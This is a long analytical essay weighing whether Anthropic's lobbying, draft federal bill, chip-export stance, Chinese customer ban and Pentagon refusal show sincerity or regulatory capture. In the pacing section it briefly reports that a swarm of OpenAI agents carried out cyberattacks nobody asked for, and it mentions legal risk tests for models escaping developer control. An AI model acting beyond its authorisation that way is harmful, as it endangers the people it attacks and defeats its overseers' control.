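One reason to call Anthropic's opposition to preemption costly is that complying with many different laws is expensive. Suppose, for illustration, that each set of rules costs a company $1 million a year, whatever its size. Fifty different state laws would cost Anthropic $50 million a year, or 0.7 per cent of the $7 billion run-rate revenue it reported in October 2025. A single federal law would cost it $1 million. On these figures, Anthropic risked paying an extra $49 million a year by opposing preemption.

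Critics can use the same figures to reach the opposite conclusion, by arguing that Anthropic could gain from raising its rivals' costs. A startup with $100 million in revenue would lose half of it to the fifty state laws, but only 1 per cent to the federal one. If the startup then closed or never grew into a competitor, Anthropic might gain more than it had paid.

The figures overstate the cost to both companies, since states often copy one another's laws. A company that has written a safety report for California can send much the same report to a state with a similar law. Anthropic already published such reports, so it probably lost more politically by opposing the moratorium than it would have spent on compliance.

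But neither argument quite fits the choice in 2025. The moratorium included no federal rule, so companies were choosing between state laws and almost no AI laws. A company that wanted only to keep its compliance costs down should have supported the moratorium. Anthropic's opposition is therefore decent evidence against the suspicion that it talks about danger to sell its products and privately hopes nobody regulates them.

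Anthropic's opposition to the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws is weak evidence against the capture charge. A company that wanted rules to hamper its rivals would have opposed the moratorium, because it would have stopped every state from passing them. A sincere company would also have opposed it, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1. To tell the two apart, we have to look at the rules Anthropic asked for and the companies that must obey them.

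### Which companies does SB 53 cover?

California's SB 53 is the best case to examine because Anthropic helped shape it and it became law. Its two tests are how much computing power a developer used to train its model and how much revenue the developer and its affiliates earned in the previous year.

| Company | Trained a model with more than 10^26 operations? | Annual revenue | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
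| A startup selling an app built on Claude | No | Any | None |
| A small developer of advanced models | Yes | $500 million or less | Publish a report on each new advanced model and report serious safety incidents |
| A large developer, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google | Yes | More than $500 million | The same, and also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks |

The critics' calculation fails for laws written like SB 53. If all fifty states copied it, Anthropic would still pay its $50 million, and the startup selling an app would pay nothing. Even the small developer would escape the heaviest duty, and few small companies can afford to train a model large enough for the law to cover.

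Amodei has long said that rules should spare smaller companies that are not working on the most advanced models, as Lawfare notes. In a post on X in early December 2026, translated in full by the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026), he says he read public choice economics, the field that produced the modern theory of capture, to see whether the accusation had merit. He concluded that capture is real in some industries but that critics mostly misapply the idea to AI. SB 53's threshold supports him where startups are concerned.

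Critics have a better argument about the laws Anthropic did not write. The moratorium would have blocked nearly all state AI laws, including laws on hiring or consumer protection that might have no revenue threshold. By helping to defeat it, Anthropic also protected rules that could burden startups. Anthropic could reply that a narrower ban would have solved this problem, and that nobody had offered one that spared the safety laws. But SB 53's threshold doesn't show that every law the Senate vote saved was harmless to small firms.

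SB 53 has also drawn the opposite criticism, that it requires too little of anyone. Lansing calls it far weaker than SB 1047, an earlier California bill. According to 凤凰网, Amodei answers that SB 53 drew partly on a stronger draft Anthropic had prepared, and that the bill's sponsor weakened it so that at least one other large AI company would stay neutral. He adds that SB 53 opened the way for Anthropic to promote stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and that the company played a key part in a still stronger law in Illinois. If that is right, Anthropic was adding to the patchwork of state laws that large companies usually fear. But this is Amodei's own account, written to answer people who accused his company of weakening regulation.

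### Do the newer proposals favour Anthropic?

The tests Anthropic proposed in June 2026 would burden developers more than SB 53's disclosure rules do, and SB 53's threshold does not determine which developers they would burden most. *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), a column in The Alpena News by the conservative commentator Erick Erickson, argues that audits are fixed costs that a large company can absorb easily but a startup cannot. He expects this problem to come from a federal approval process tied to model size. He has a point about the choice of threshold, because a well-funded startup can train a very large model before it earns any revenue. A rule based on model size would bind that startup, while a rule based on revenue would not.

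Erickson thinks Meta is the most exposed competitor, because it releases models that anyone can download. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* makes a related argument. It describes restrictions on open models as the first pillar of Amodei's plan, which the government would carry out through its power to block models that fail safety tests. A developer cannot recall or repair a model once people have copied it, so a test for misuse may be harder for an open model to pass than for one that Anthropic runs on its own computers. A rule worded the same way for every company could therefore hurt Meta more than Anthropic.

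Of Anthropic's proposals, this is the most plausible case of raising rivals' costs. The commercial advantage and the safety argument both come from the fact that an open model can't be recalled, which is why a dangerous one is so worrying.

Erickson also complains that Amodei's September essay on slowing AI never mentions product liability. Supporting liability is a fair test of which burdens a company volunteers for, because liability grows with the harm a company's products do and so would cost Anthropic more than it costs a small firm. But Anthropic's draft federal bill did leave room for that burden by preserving state common law on liability.

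In the prospectus, Anthropic warns of slower growth "relative to competitors" but doesn't estimate how likely that is, so the warning can't show who would suffer most. Lansing also quotes a passage in which Anthropic tells investors that the measures it advocates would apply to it and could slow its growth, without comparing itself to competitors. Still, Anthropic could fall behind if it followed a standard early and its rivals did not, or if regulators punished it for disclosing problems that others kept quiet, which is another danger it lists.

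### The $40 million

Anthropic has also paid to influence the rules. In July 2026 it announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, on top of $20 million in February, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026). Public First Action is a lobbying organisation that supports two political action committees, according to *Anthropic再捐2000万支持AI监管政策* (2026) from the Chinese financial site 中财网. People often mistake it for a super PAC, an American campaign committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums. The two committees it supports have backed candidates from both parties, including the Republican senator Pete Ricketts and Brian Poindexter, a Democrat running for the House in Ohio.

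Two former members of Congress founded the group in late 2025 to oppose a rival network that resists strict AI regulation. The network's backers include Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Amodei describes Anthropic's spending as mainly a defence against that network and the federal attempts at preemption. He also gave $1 million of his own money to a super PAC that favours AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*).

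The donations are a sunk cost, but so is advertising, which companies buy because they expect a return. Suppose friendlier rules would be worth $5 billion to Anthropic over many years, less than half of 1 per cent of the roughly $1.1 trillion market value that FutureSearch expected the company to have. If donating $40 million raised the chance of getting those rules by one percentage point, the expected gain would be $50 million, so even a company with no interest in safety could have reason to donate.

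The size of the gifts is therefore poor evidence of sincerity, and it matters less than what the money was meant to achieve. Calling the gifts a sacrifice exaggerates, since they are an ordinary purchase of influence, like those made by OpenAI's president and Andreessen. They do show that Anthropic cares about the outcome, which its opposition to the moratorium had already suggested.

Anthropic's spokesperson said the donated money could not go towards influencing any federal, state or local election. The gift could still affect elections indirectly, because a group that uses it to pay for lobbying can spend more of its other funds on campaigns.

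### A slowdown that needs permission

In September 2026 the debate moved from state laws to competition law. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed slowing the improvement of AI models so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. His plan had three steps: independent evaluators working inside each company, coordination among AI companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments.

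Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI would match it. The second step is legally risky because the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids competitors to make agreements that restrain trade, and an agreement to improve products more slowly could be one. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination would need government support.

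Sacks, by then no longer Trump's AI adviser, thought this was the old plan in a new form. "Stop pretending antitrust law has to be suspended so you can form a cartel," he wrote, as quoted in The Alpena News. He also disputed the independence of METR, the evaluator Amodei had named as an example, because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Critics of big business agreed with him about the antitrust exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the industry's request "a ruse" and set out how companies could hold safety talks without an exemption.

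The cartel argument deserves attention because a company loses much less by slowing down with its rivals than by slowing down alone. Imagine four AI companies that each spend $10 billion a year trying to overtake the others. If all four cut that to $6 billion, each saves $4 billion and none falls behind, but their customers wait longer for better models. If only one company cuts its spending, it saves the same amount but may lose its place in the market. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

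In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's concern may be genuine, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all.

Some facts don't fit the cartel theory well. Companies that fix prices or output normally hide it, whereas Amodei published his proposal and asked the government to get involved. The evaluators would make it harder for any company, including Anthropic, to cheat. And if competition makes companies careless, a safety agreement has to restrain competition in some way. A court or regulator would need to ask whether the limits went further than safety required.

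Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, describes a narrower bill that Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced in July to let AI companies share information about threats. Sharing a warning about an attack is very different from agreeing on how fast to release models, so support for the bill is weak evidence of a wish to form a cartel.

The essay soon exposed Anthropic to legal risk. Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging, on the basis of the companies' public statements, that they had agreed to slow AI. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, notes that the complaint uses both Amodei's remark about needing a waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. Similar public statements do not by themselves prove an agreement. Still, Amodei could foresee the risk, since he had raised the antitrust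 problem himself. That makes the essay somewhat costlier for Anthropic than it first appears, though the slowdown it asks for might cost the company little.

### The bill that leaked

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. The draft would have independent evaluators examine AI companies and their most advanced models. It would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people (CNA, *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, 2026). The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*,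 2026).

The draft would override SB 53, the law Anthropic had endorsed a year earlier, along with New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of Obernolte and Trahan's June draft. Both would override the same kind of state law and leave child safety laws alone, but Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

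Safety advocates objected to several other parts:

- Evaluators would need no licence and would face no federal standards, and the companies they examined could pay them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.
- The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model. The court would weigh the harm of blocking it, but the draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving it available. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the bill made him "viscerally angry".
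- Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules.

The last objection is especially awkward for Anthropic because, as Hashim points out, Clark had recently said that AI might be fully able to improve itself within a year. Someone who believes that should want a law that regulators can update quickly. The draft did contain some stronger provisions than the FRONTIER Act, including rules on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research.

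### Anthropic's explanation

Anthropic at first defended its leaked AI bill. A spokesperson called its contents "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to Bot Mutiny. Gold (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* that the criticism put the company on the defensive. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that within days the company promised changes.

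The fullest early explanation of the draft bill came from Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, reproduces it with a reply to each point. Cimino said the draft put Anthropic's June proposals into legislative language because congressional offices had asked for it, and that it left out newer ideas such as pacing. He said Anthropic's position since 2024 had been that preemption should be narrow and accepted only in return for a very strong federal standard. He promised to make clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut a model down. He also said some members of Congress will hardly consider a safety law that does not limit other regulation.

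Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and takes its dangers seriously, replied that this was nowhere near a very strong standard. He thought a government facing a dangerous model should be able to take it down first and argue in court afterwards.

Cimino defended the damage threshold by saying that it came from California law. That law, SB 53, uses the same number to define the risks that companies must plan for and report. Anthropic's draft let the government block a model only if the danger met that threshold and was also imminent. A threshold can be reasonable for disclosure rules but much too high for deciding when the government may block a model.

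In his December post, Amodei accepted responsibility for two mistakes in the draft, which looked like a complete bill and had too broad a preemption clause. He said he had not read the text because the company had never meant it as a serious attempt to pass a law. He still defended the role of the courts, arguing that an agency with unlimited power to block models can become lax because nobody makes it explain its decisions, while one that must justify itself to a judge has to be rigorous. This is possible, but he supported it in the post only with a general observation about agencies, without an example. His argument also doesn't explain why the court should weigh the harm on only one side.

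### What the draft does to the earlier signal

The draft does not fit Sacks's version of the capture charge very well. Cheap audits and a high bar for blocking models would help OpenAI and Google as much as Anthropic, so the draft is poorly suited to raising rivals' costs. The draft fits better with corrosive capture, the weakening of rules to suit an industry. Sacks accused Anthropic of wanting too much regulation, whereas the critics here, Calvin and Hashim, accused it of settling for too little.

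Fear of the White House, a motive somewhere between principle and greed, could explain part of the draft. Hashim calls the draft the work of a company that "a capricious executive branch" had targeted, and quotes an earlier remark by Mowshowitz that Anthropic fears the enforcement of rules against itself more than a failure to enforce them against everyone. The government had switched off Fable 5 in June without going to court, and after that any company, sincere or selfish, might want a judge's protection. But this fear does not explain why states should lose the power to suspend a model, or why evaluators should need no qualifications.

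Anthropic did not expect the public to see the draft, so it matters more than its modest role in the company's lobbying would suggest. A confidential bill is better evidence than an essay for the same reason that Amodei's private emails to the Pentagon were better evidence for Anthropic than the company's public statements.

An observer might start at even odds that Anthropic wants strong rules even when they constrain it, and move to 2 to 1 in favour after its stand against the moratorium. If a company that wanted strong rules would circulate such a draft with probability 0.2, and a company that wanted comfortable ones would do so with probability 0.5, the likelihood ratio is 0.4. The observer's odds would then fall to 0.8 to 1, or about 44 per cent, slightly below where they started. An observer who accepts that the draft was a hurried response to requests might raise the first probability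 to 0.4. The odds would then be 1.6 to 1, or about 62 per cent, and most of the earlier shift would remain.

Anthropic has since taken a stronger stand against preemption than any it took in 2025, when it preferred a single national standard. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called for legislation covering risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing. A week later he wrote that federal law should mainly set a minimum that states could exceed.

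Anthropic also had less to lose by taking this position. Democrats had won both houses of Congress and would take control in January (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). Their leaders wanted an AI law, and Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act so that it would no longer override stronger state laws. A company seeking influence with the new majority would have had reason to take much the same position.

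A rewritten bill would be better evidence than these statements, because outsiders could compare it with the first clause by clause. Cimino promised revised language on preemption in October. 凤凰网 reported that by December Amodei was unsure whether Anthropic would draft legislative text again or offer Congress a looser framework. If there is no new text, the best evidence will be which bills Anthropic supports and what changes it asks their sponsors to make.

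## What did the quarrel with Nvidia and the limits on Chinese customers cost?

Two months before the House passed its moratorium on state AI laws, Anthropic was already asking the Trump administration for tighter export controls, which are government limits on selling certain technologies abroad, to keep advanced AI chips out of China. That set it against Nvidia, which designs the leading chips and later invested in Anthropic. Anthropic's defenders cite the quarrel as a cost, along with the revenue the company gave up in September 2025 when it stopped serving Chinese-owned companies.

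### Why the two companies disagree

Training an advanced model takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, and China can make relatively few. In a post that Anthropic published on 27 July 2026, Amodei argued that China therefore cannot build more powerful models than the United States without American chips. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will get ahead in AI and use it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. He considers withholding chips the most direct way to prevent this.

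Nvidia loses sales under such controls. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, said in May 2025 that China's AI market was worth $50 billion but was effectively closed to American industry. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) also sets his strategic argument beside Amodei's. Huang argues that if American suppliers can't sell in China, Huawei will grow in a protected market there and spread its technical standards. He thinks the United States made this mistake with 5G mobile networks. Each company says its preferred policy would keep America ahead, and critics of each can point out that it would profit from that policy.

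### The public exchanges

In March 2025 Anthropic asked the administration to restrict Nvidia's H20, a chip the existing controls did not cover. It called the gap a loophole, according to Export Compliance Daily's *AI Firm Calls on Trump to Tighten Chip Controls* (2025).

At the end of April, Anthropic commented on the Diffusion Rule, a regulation from the last days of the Biden administration that sorted countries into three tiers. Countries in the middle tier could buy the equivalent of 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without a licence. Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) proposed spending more on enforcement and lowering that limit, because smugglers could make repeated purchases just below it. It also proposed letting middle-tier countries with secure data centres buy more chips under agreements between governments. Anthropic said smugglers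 had hidden processors in prosthetic baby bumps and packed others with live lobsters.

Nvidia said American firms should innovate rather than "tell tall tales", Fortune reported. Nvidia also accused Anthropic of using policy to suppress competition, according to TechRepublic's *Lobsters, Prosthetics, AI Chips Smuggling … Oh My!*. That accusation was a form of the capture charge, and Nvidia made it more than five months before Sacks made his.

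Huang went further in Paris that June, saying that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said and that Amodei believed AI was "so scary that only they should do it" (Fortune, 2025). TechSpot's *Jensen Huang hits back at Anthropic CEO's warning* reports Anthropic's reply that Huang was attributing views to Amodei that he had not expressed.

Policy then shifted in Nvidia's favour. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, to approved Chinese customers if 25 per cent of the proceeds went to the US government. In an interview at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026, Amodei called the decision "crazy" and compared it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026) reported. In July Huang warned Washington against "science fiction" fears of AI.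 Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026) noted that he named no company.

By the end of 2026 the argument about smuggling had turned against Nvidia. Huang resigned in November during a scandal, returned that month, and answered senators' questions about chips reaching China on 3 December, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Schifrin reported in *Bessent accuses Lutnick of failing to prevent China from obtaining Nvidia chips* (2026) that the treasury secretary publicly blamed the commerce secretary.

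Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that China has obtained restricted Nvidia chips that draw more than 1.5 gigawatts of power. They note that China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan, by value, than Taiwan records as exports to China. This is probably because China lists where goods were made and Taiwan lists where it sent them, so servers that pass through Malaysia appear only in China's figures. The evidence is indirect, because the customs category includes ordinary servers, and the analysts infer AI chips from average prices of $350,000 to $450,000 a unit. EconoTimes also reports that the House committees investigating Nvidia had not established that any chips were diverted. Still, Anthropic's claim that smuggling was a major problem now looks much better supported than Nvidia's dismissal of it, though Anthropic could still have had selfish reasons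 for raising it.

### Did Anthropic lose money or chips?

On 18 November 2025, after the exchanges over smuggling and Huang's remarks in Paris, Nvidia still committed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic. Microsoft, which had also differed with Anthropic over chip controls according to Semafor, committed up to $5 billion. Anthropic agreed in return to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's cloud business, Azure. Anthropic kept speaking publicly about China after the deal, and two weeks later Chhabra testified to the Senate about how to counter it in AI.

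eWeek's *Davos 2026* (2026) remarked that it is unusual to rebuke one's own investor. The timing made it bolder, because Nvidia had probably not yet paid. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* lists "a portion" of the Microsoft and Nvidia money in a funding round that Anthropic announced on 12 February, three weeks after Davos.

But Anthropic risked much less than $10 billion, because Nvidia would get shares for its money. If Nvidia had withdrawn, Anthropic could have sold those shares to someone else, and it raised $30 billion in that round. Suppose Amodei saw a 10 per cent chance that his remarks would drive Nvidia away, and that other buyers would have paid 5 per cent less. The expected cost would then have been 0.1 × 0.05 × $10 billion, or $50 million. Even that may be too high, since Nvidia had agreed to invest after a year of public insults between the two companies.

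In March 2026 Huang said Nvidia would probably not invest again in Anthropic or OpenAI, and gave the companies' planned stock market listings as the reason, Babu reported for Reuters. Because he included OpenAI and gave that reason, his remark is weak evidence of a delayed punishment for Anthropic.

A cut in Anthropic's chip supply would have hurt far more. Computing was Anthropic's largest operating expense, at $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 against revenue of $11.6 billion, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). But Anthropic mostly rents its computers from cloud companies, and two of the largest, Google and Amazon, design their own AI chips. It has committed at least $121.3 billion to Google and $110 billion to Amazon, compared with $44.9 billion to Microsoft, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*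 (Sean, 2026). Anthropic also built software that assigns each task to whichever type of chip suits it, which makes the company less dependent on any one supplier.

There is no public evidence that Nvidia reduced Anthropic's supply or gave it worse terms. Between May and October 2026, after the remarks in Davos, Anthropic agreed to rent up to $120.5 billion of computing from SpaceX, all of it on Nvidia chips that SpaceX owns. The prices in such contracts are mostly secret, and Nvidia could have quietly favoured cloud companies that serve other labs, so a small penalty might never become public. But a serious penalty would be hard to reconcile with rentals on this scale.

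Anthropic therefore had less to lose from this quarrel than most AI companies would have. The same statements would have been a stronger signal from a developer that relied entirely on Nvidia.

### The customers Anthropic turned away

The decision about Chinese-owned customers is better evidence of a sacrifice. Anthropic already refused to serve customers inside China, but Chinese companies could still use Claude through subsidiaries in other countries. On 4 September 2025 it barred any organisation more than 50 per cent owned by companies from regions it does not serve, wherever that organisation operates. The Decoder reported that the change could affect ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) called it the first public move of its kind by a major American AI company.

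TRT World reported that the limits on Chinese customers could reduce Anthropic's revenue by hundreds of millions of dollars. An Anthropic executive gave that estimate to the Financial Times, according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). Nobody outside the company has checked it, and it is unclear how much was existing business and how much was expected growth. The executive had a reason to give a high figure, since a large loss makes the decision look more principled, but also a reason to give a low one, since Anthropic had announced a $13 billion funding round two days earlier and lost sales could worry new investors.

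If the true figure was $300 million a year, it equalled about 6 per cent of the $5 billion run-rate revenue that Anthropic reported that week, and three times the annual ceiling of the Pentagon contract. The decision also largely meets the tests for a costly choice. Anthropic made it voluntarily, no official had threatened the company, and the executive's estimate shows that its leaders expected to lose money. The evidence is weaker because Anthropic can readmit these customers whenever it likes, though it would have to explain why they were no longer dangerous.

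Even an insincere company could have had reasons to turn away Chinese customers. Anthropic had signed its agreement with the Pentagon two months earlier, and being strict about China is popular with both parties in Washington. Anthropic's announcement, *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), gave a commercial reason alongside the military ones. It said Chinese-controlled companies could use Claude to improve their own models through distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) and then compete globally with American and allied companies.

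### How the stand could pay for itself

Critics start from that commercial reason. Anthropic sells access to closed models, which run only on computers it controls or rents. Its cheapest competition comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without paying the developer, and many of the best are Chinese. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that in July 2026 a Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3, came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Customers who can get nearly the same quality for much less have little reason to pay Anthropic's prices.

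Chinese developers need chips to train their models, and distillation lets them manage with fewer. Amodei wrote in July that distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones and partly evades the chip controls. If the government stopped both chip smuggling and distillation, the Chinese models would fall further behind and Anthropic could charge more for its own. He presents these measures as protection against an authoritarian state, but they would also protect his company from its cheapest competitors.

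The figures make this plausible. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 came to $46.4 billion at an annual rate. If weaker Chinese competition raised that by only 0.65 per cent, Anthropic would gain about $300 million a year, enough to replace the revenue from the customers it turned away in this example.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher known for his work on open models, made the capture charge against Anthropic in June 2026 and added that most of the company's employees do not see it. If he is right, the staff's evident sincerity and willingness to give up revenue for the cause are weak evidence against the charge. His claim also makes the charge harder to prove by Carpenter and Moss's strict standard, because outsiders would need documents or testimony from the few people inside Anthropic who can see an intention to capture regulation.

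The critics' case has a gap, which appears when we ask who would share the gains.

| Measure | Whom it holds back | Who gains commercially |
|---|---|---|
| Controls on chip exports to China | Chinese developers | All American developers |
| Action against distillation | Developers who copy stronger models, many of them Chinese | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others whose models they copy |
| Safety tests for all highly capable models | Possibly open-weight developers most | Developers of closed models |
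| Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned customers | The customers it turned away | Any rival that still serves them |

None of these measures gives Anthropic an advantage over OpenAI or Google, its strongest competitors, and the last one could send them business. Anthropic would also take all the political damage from campaigning for chip controls while sharing the benefit with its rivals, so a purely selfish company would rather let someone else campaign. Anthropic could also have campaigned without giving up any customers, though it would have been somewhat embarrassing to keep selling to Tencent's foreign subsidiaries.

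### The national security reply

Supporters of the controls answer that a policy can be good for Anthropic and necessary for the country. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times more powerful than Huawei's best. He cited an estimate that in 2026 Huawei would produce only 1 to 2 per cent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States. He argued that China's main weakness in AI is its shortage of computing power, and that the shortage will last only if American policy preserves it.

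In supporting limits on China's access to AI chips, Anthropic joined a large existing coalition that included many people with no AI models to sell. The first broad controls on these chips date from 2022, before Anthropic had released a chatbot. Burnham (2026), an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, wants Congress to tighten controls on Japanese and Dutch chipmaking machines as well. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Sen. Banks's office, reproduces a report that three bills against Chinese access to chips might be added to the annual defence bill. A House committee had already advanced versions of them with support from both parties.

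Chinese models have stayed close to the frontier despite four years of controls, which is the hardest fact for this side to explain. Huang takes their progress as proof that restrictions only strengthen Chinese competitors. In a policy paper described by The Decoder, Anthropic blames smuggling, Chinese companies' use of American chips in foreign data centres, and distillation. The trade figures partly support Anthropic's explanation, but they can't show how good Chinese models would be if the controls worked, or how quickly Huawei would improve without American competition in China.

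Huang's argument deserves the same suspicion as Amodei's, because Nvidia also asks for the policy that suits it. If the controls do protect the public, a chipmaker that gets them relaxed to sell more chips is practising corrosive capture.

### Which accusation does this test?

Sacks accused Anthropic of scheming against American startups and rivals. Controls on sales to China have little bearing on that charge, because a company with such a scheme might support or oppose them. The quarrel with Nvidia also did Anthropic too little harm to be strong evidence of anything.

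Turning away Chinese customers is evidence that Anthropic's warnings, at least about China, are more than marketing, because a company that only wanted to sound worried could have published the same warnings and kept the revenue. But the episode bears mainly on the charge that Anthropic believes what is convenient for it. No sacrifice can refute that charge, and the distillation argument gives it real support.

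Amodei had a chance to ask for more protection in July 2026, when some officials were considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Critics accused Anthropic of wanting the ban to protect its business, according to PPC Land. Amodei rejected the ban, writing that it "would protect US AI companies from competition, but that has never been my goal". He gave up little by saying this under public pressure, and he continued to support the other measures.

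Amodei also declined to sign an open letter defending open-weight models, although Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI had signed it. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), this left Anthropic alone in defending a business model that Google and OpenAI still depend on. Signing would have been the easy way to answer the accusation. Amodei said he disagreed with the letter's claims that open models make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely, especially in biology, where an attacker might make a virus quickly and a defence could take years. His refusal is consistent with that belief, but also with wanting to keep the case for restrictions alive.

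The government's decisions are better evidence of what Anthropic's lobbying achieved. The government relaxed the rules on the H200 in December 2025 over Anthropic's objections, and the Commerce Department issued a new rule on chip exports on 19 November 2026, after the scandal at Nvidia. Anthropic got little of what it wanted when it was among those lobbying hardest, so if the controls do come to favour it, its lobbying will be only a small part of the reason.

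## Did reputation and sales repay the losses?

Refusing the Pentagon's terms brought Anthropic a more visible return than any other choice its defenders cite. On 28 February 2026, the day after President Trump and Pete Hegseth announced their penalties, Claude overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States. Digiday's *In graphic detail* suggested that the $200 million contract "may turn out to be the best marketing spend in Silicon Valley for years". If that is right, and if Anthropic's leaders saw it coming, the refusal is weak evidence of their principles.

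### Who counted the downloads?

Most of the independent figures come from Sensor Tower, a firm that estimates how people use apps and sells the data. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) gives the firm's estimates for the days around the refusal. Claude's US downloads rose 37 per cent on 27 February and another 51 per cent on 28 February, so they roughly doubled in two days. Revenue from subscriptions bought in the app rose 28 per cent and then 25 per cent, or 60 per cent in total. On 2 March Claude had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time.

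Over the same weekend, many people turned against ChatGPT because of OpenAI's own agreement with the Pentagon. US uninstalls of the app rose 295 per cent from Friday to Saturday, compared with an average daily change of 9 per cent over the previous month. One-star reviews rose 775 per cent.

These percentages make the boycott look larger than it was. Lee doesn't give the number of uninstalls. ChatGPT had only 2 per cent fewer daily US users than the week before, and its mobile audience was still 60 times the size of Claude's. ChatGPT received just over 5,000 one-star reviews on 2 March, when it had about 900 million users, and posting a review is free.

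Similarweb, another data firm, estimated that Claude had 185,510 downloads on 1 March, up 69 per cent from the day before, and that ChatGPT had 312,210, up 4 per cent. Sensor Tower estimated that ChatGPT's US downloads fell 5 per cent that day. The two firms agree that Claude's downloads surged but disagree about ChatGPT's, and both firms' figures are estimates.

The most impressive claims came from Anthropic itself. In *Anthropic's Ethical Stand Could Be Paying Off*, Harbaugh quotes a spokesperson as saying that the company had broken its sign-up record every day since early in the week of the refusal. Anthropic's chief product officer put downloads at more than a million a day. EMARKETER's *Claude surges past ChatGPT on iOS* cites a spokesperson as saying that free users had grown by more than 60 per cent since January and that paid subscribers had "more than doubled this year". No outside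 body has confirmed these numbers, and the subscriber claim covers the two months since 1 January, not just the few days since the refusal.

### How much of the climb came before the penalties?

Claude's position in Apple's US chart of free apps shows how much had already happened.

| Date in 2026 | Claude's rank | Source of the rank | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January | 131st | Sensor Tower | |
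| 8 February | 42nd | Anthropic | Day of the Super Bowl |
| 22 February | 22nd or lower | Sensor Tower | Two days before Hegseth's ultimatum |
| 25 February | 6th | Sensor Tower | The day after the ultimatum |
| 26 February | 4th | Sensor Tower | Amodei refuses |
| 28 February | 1st | Sensor Tower | The day after the penalties and OpenAI's announcement |

Claude had climbed 125 of the 130 App Store places by 25 February, before Amodei refused and the government penalised the company. *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) links the earlier rise to Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements, which mocked OpenAI for putting advertising in ChatGPT. It says only that OpenAI's Pentagon contract "may have helped" with the last step.

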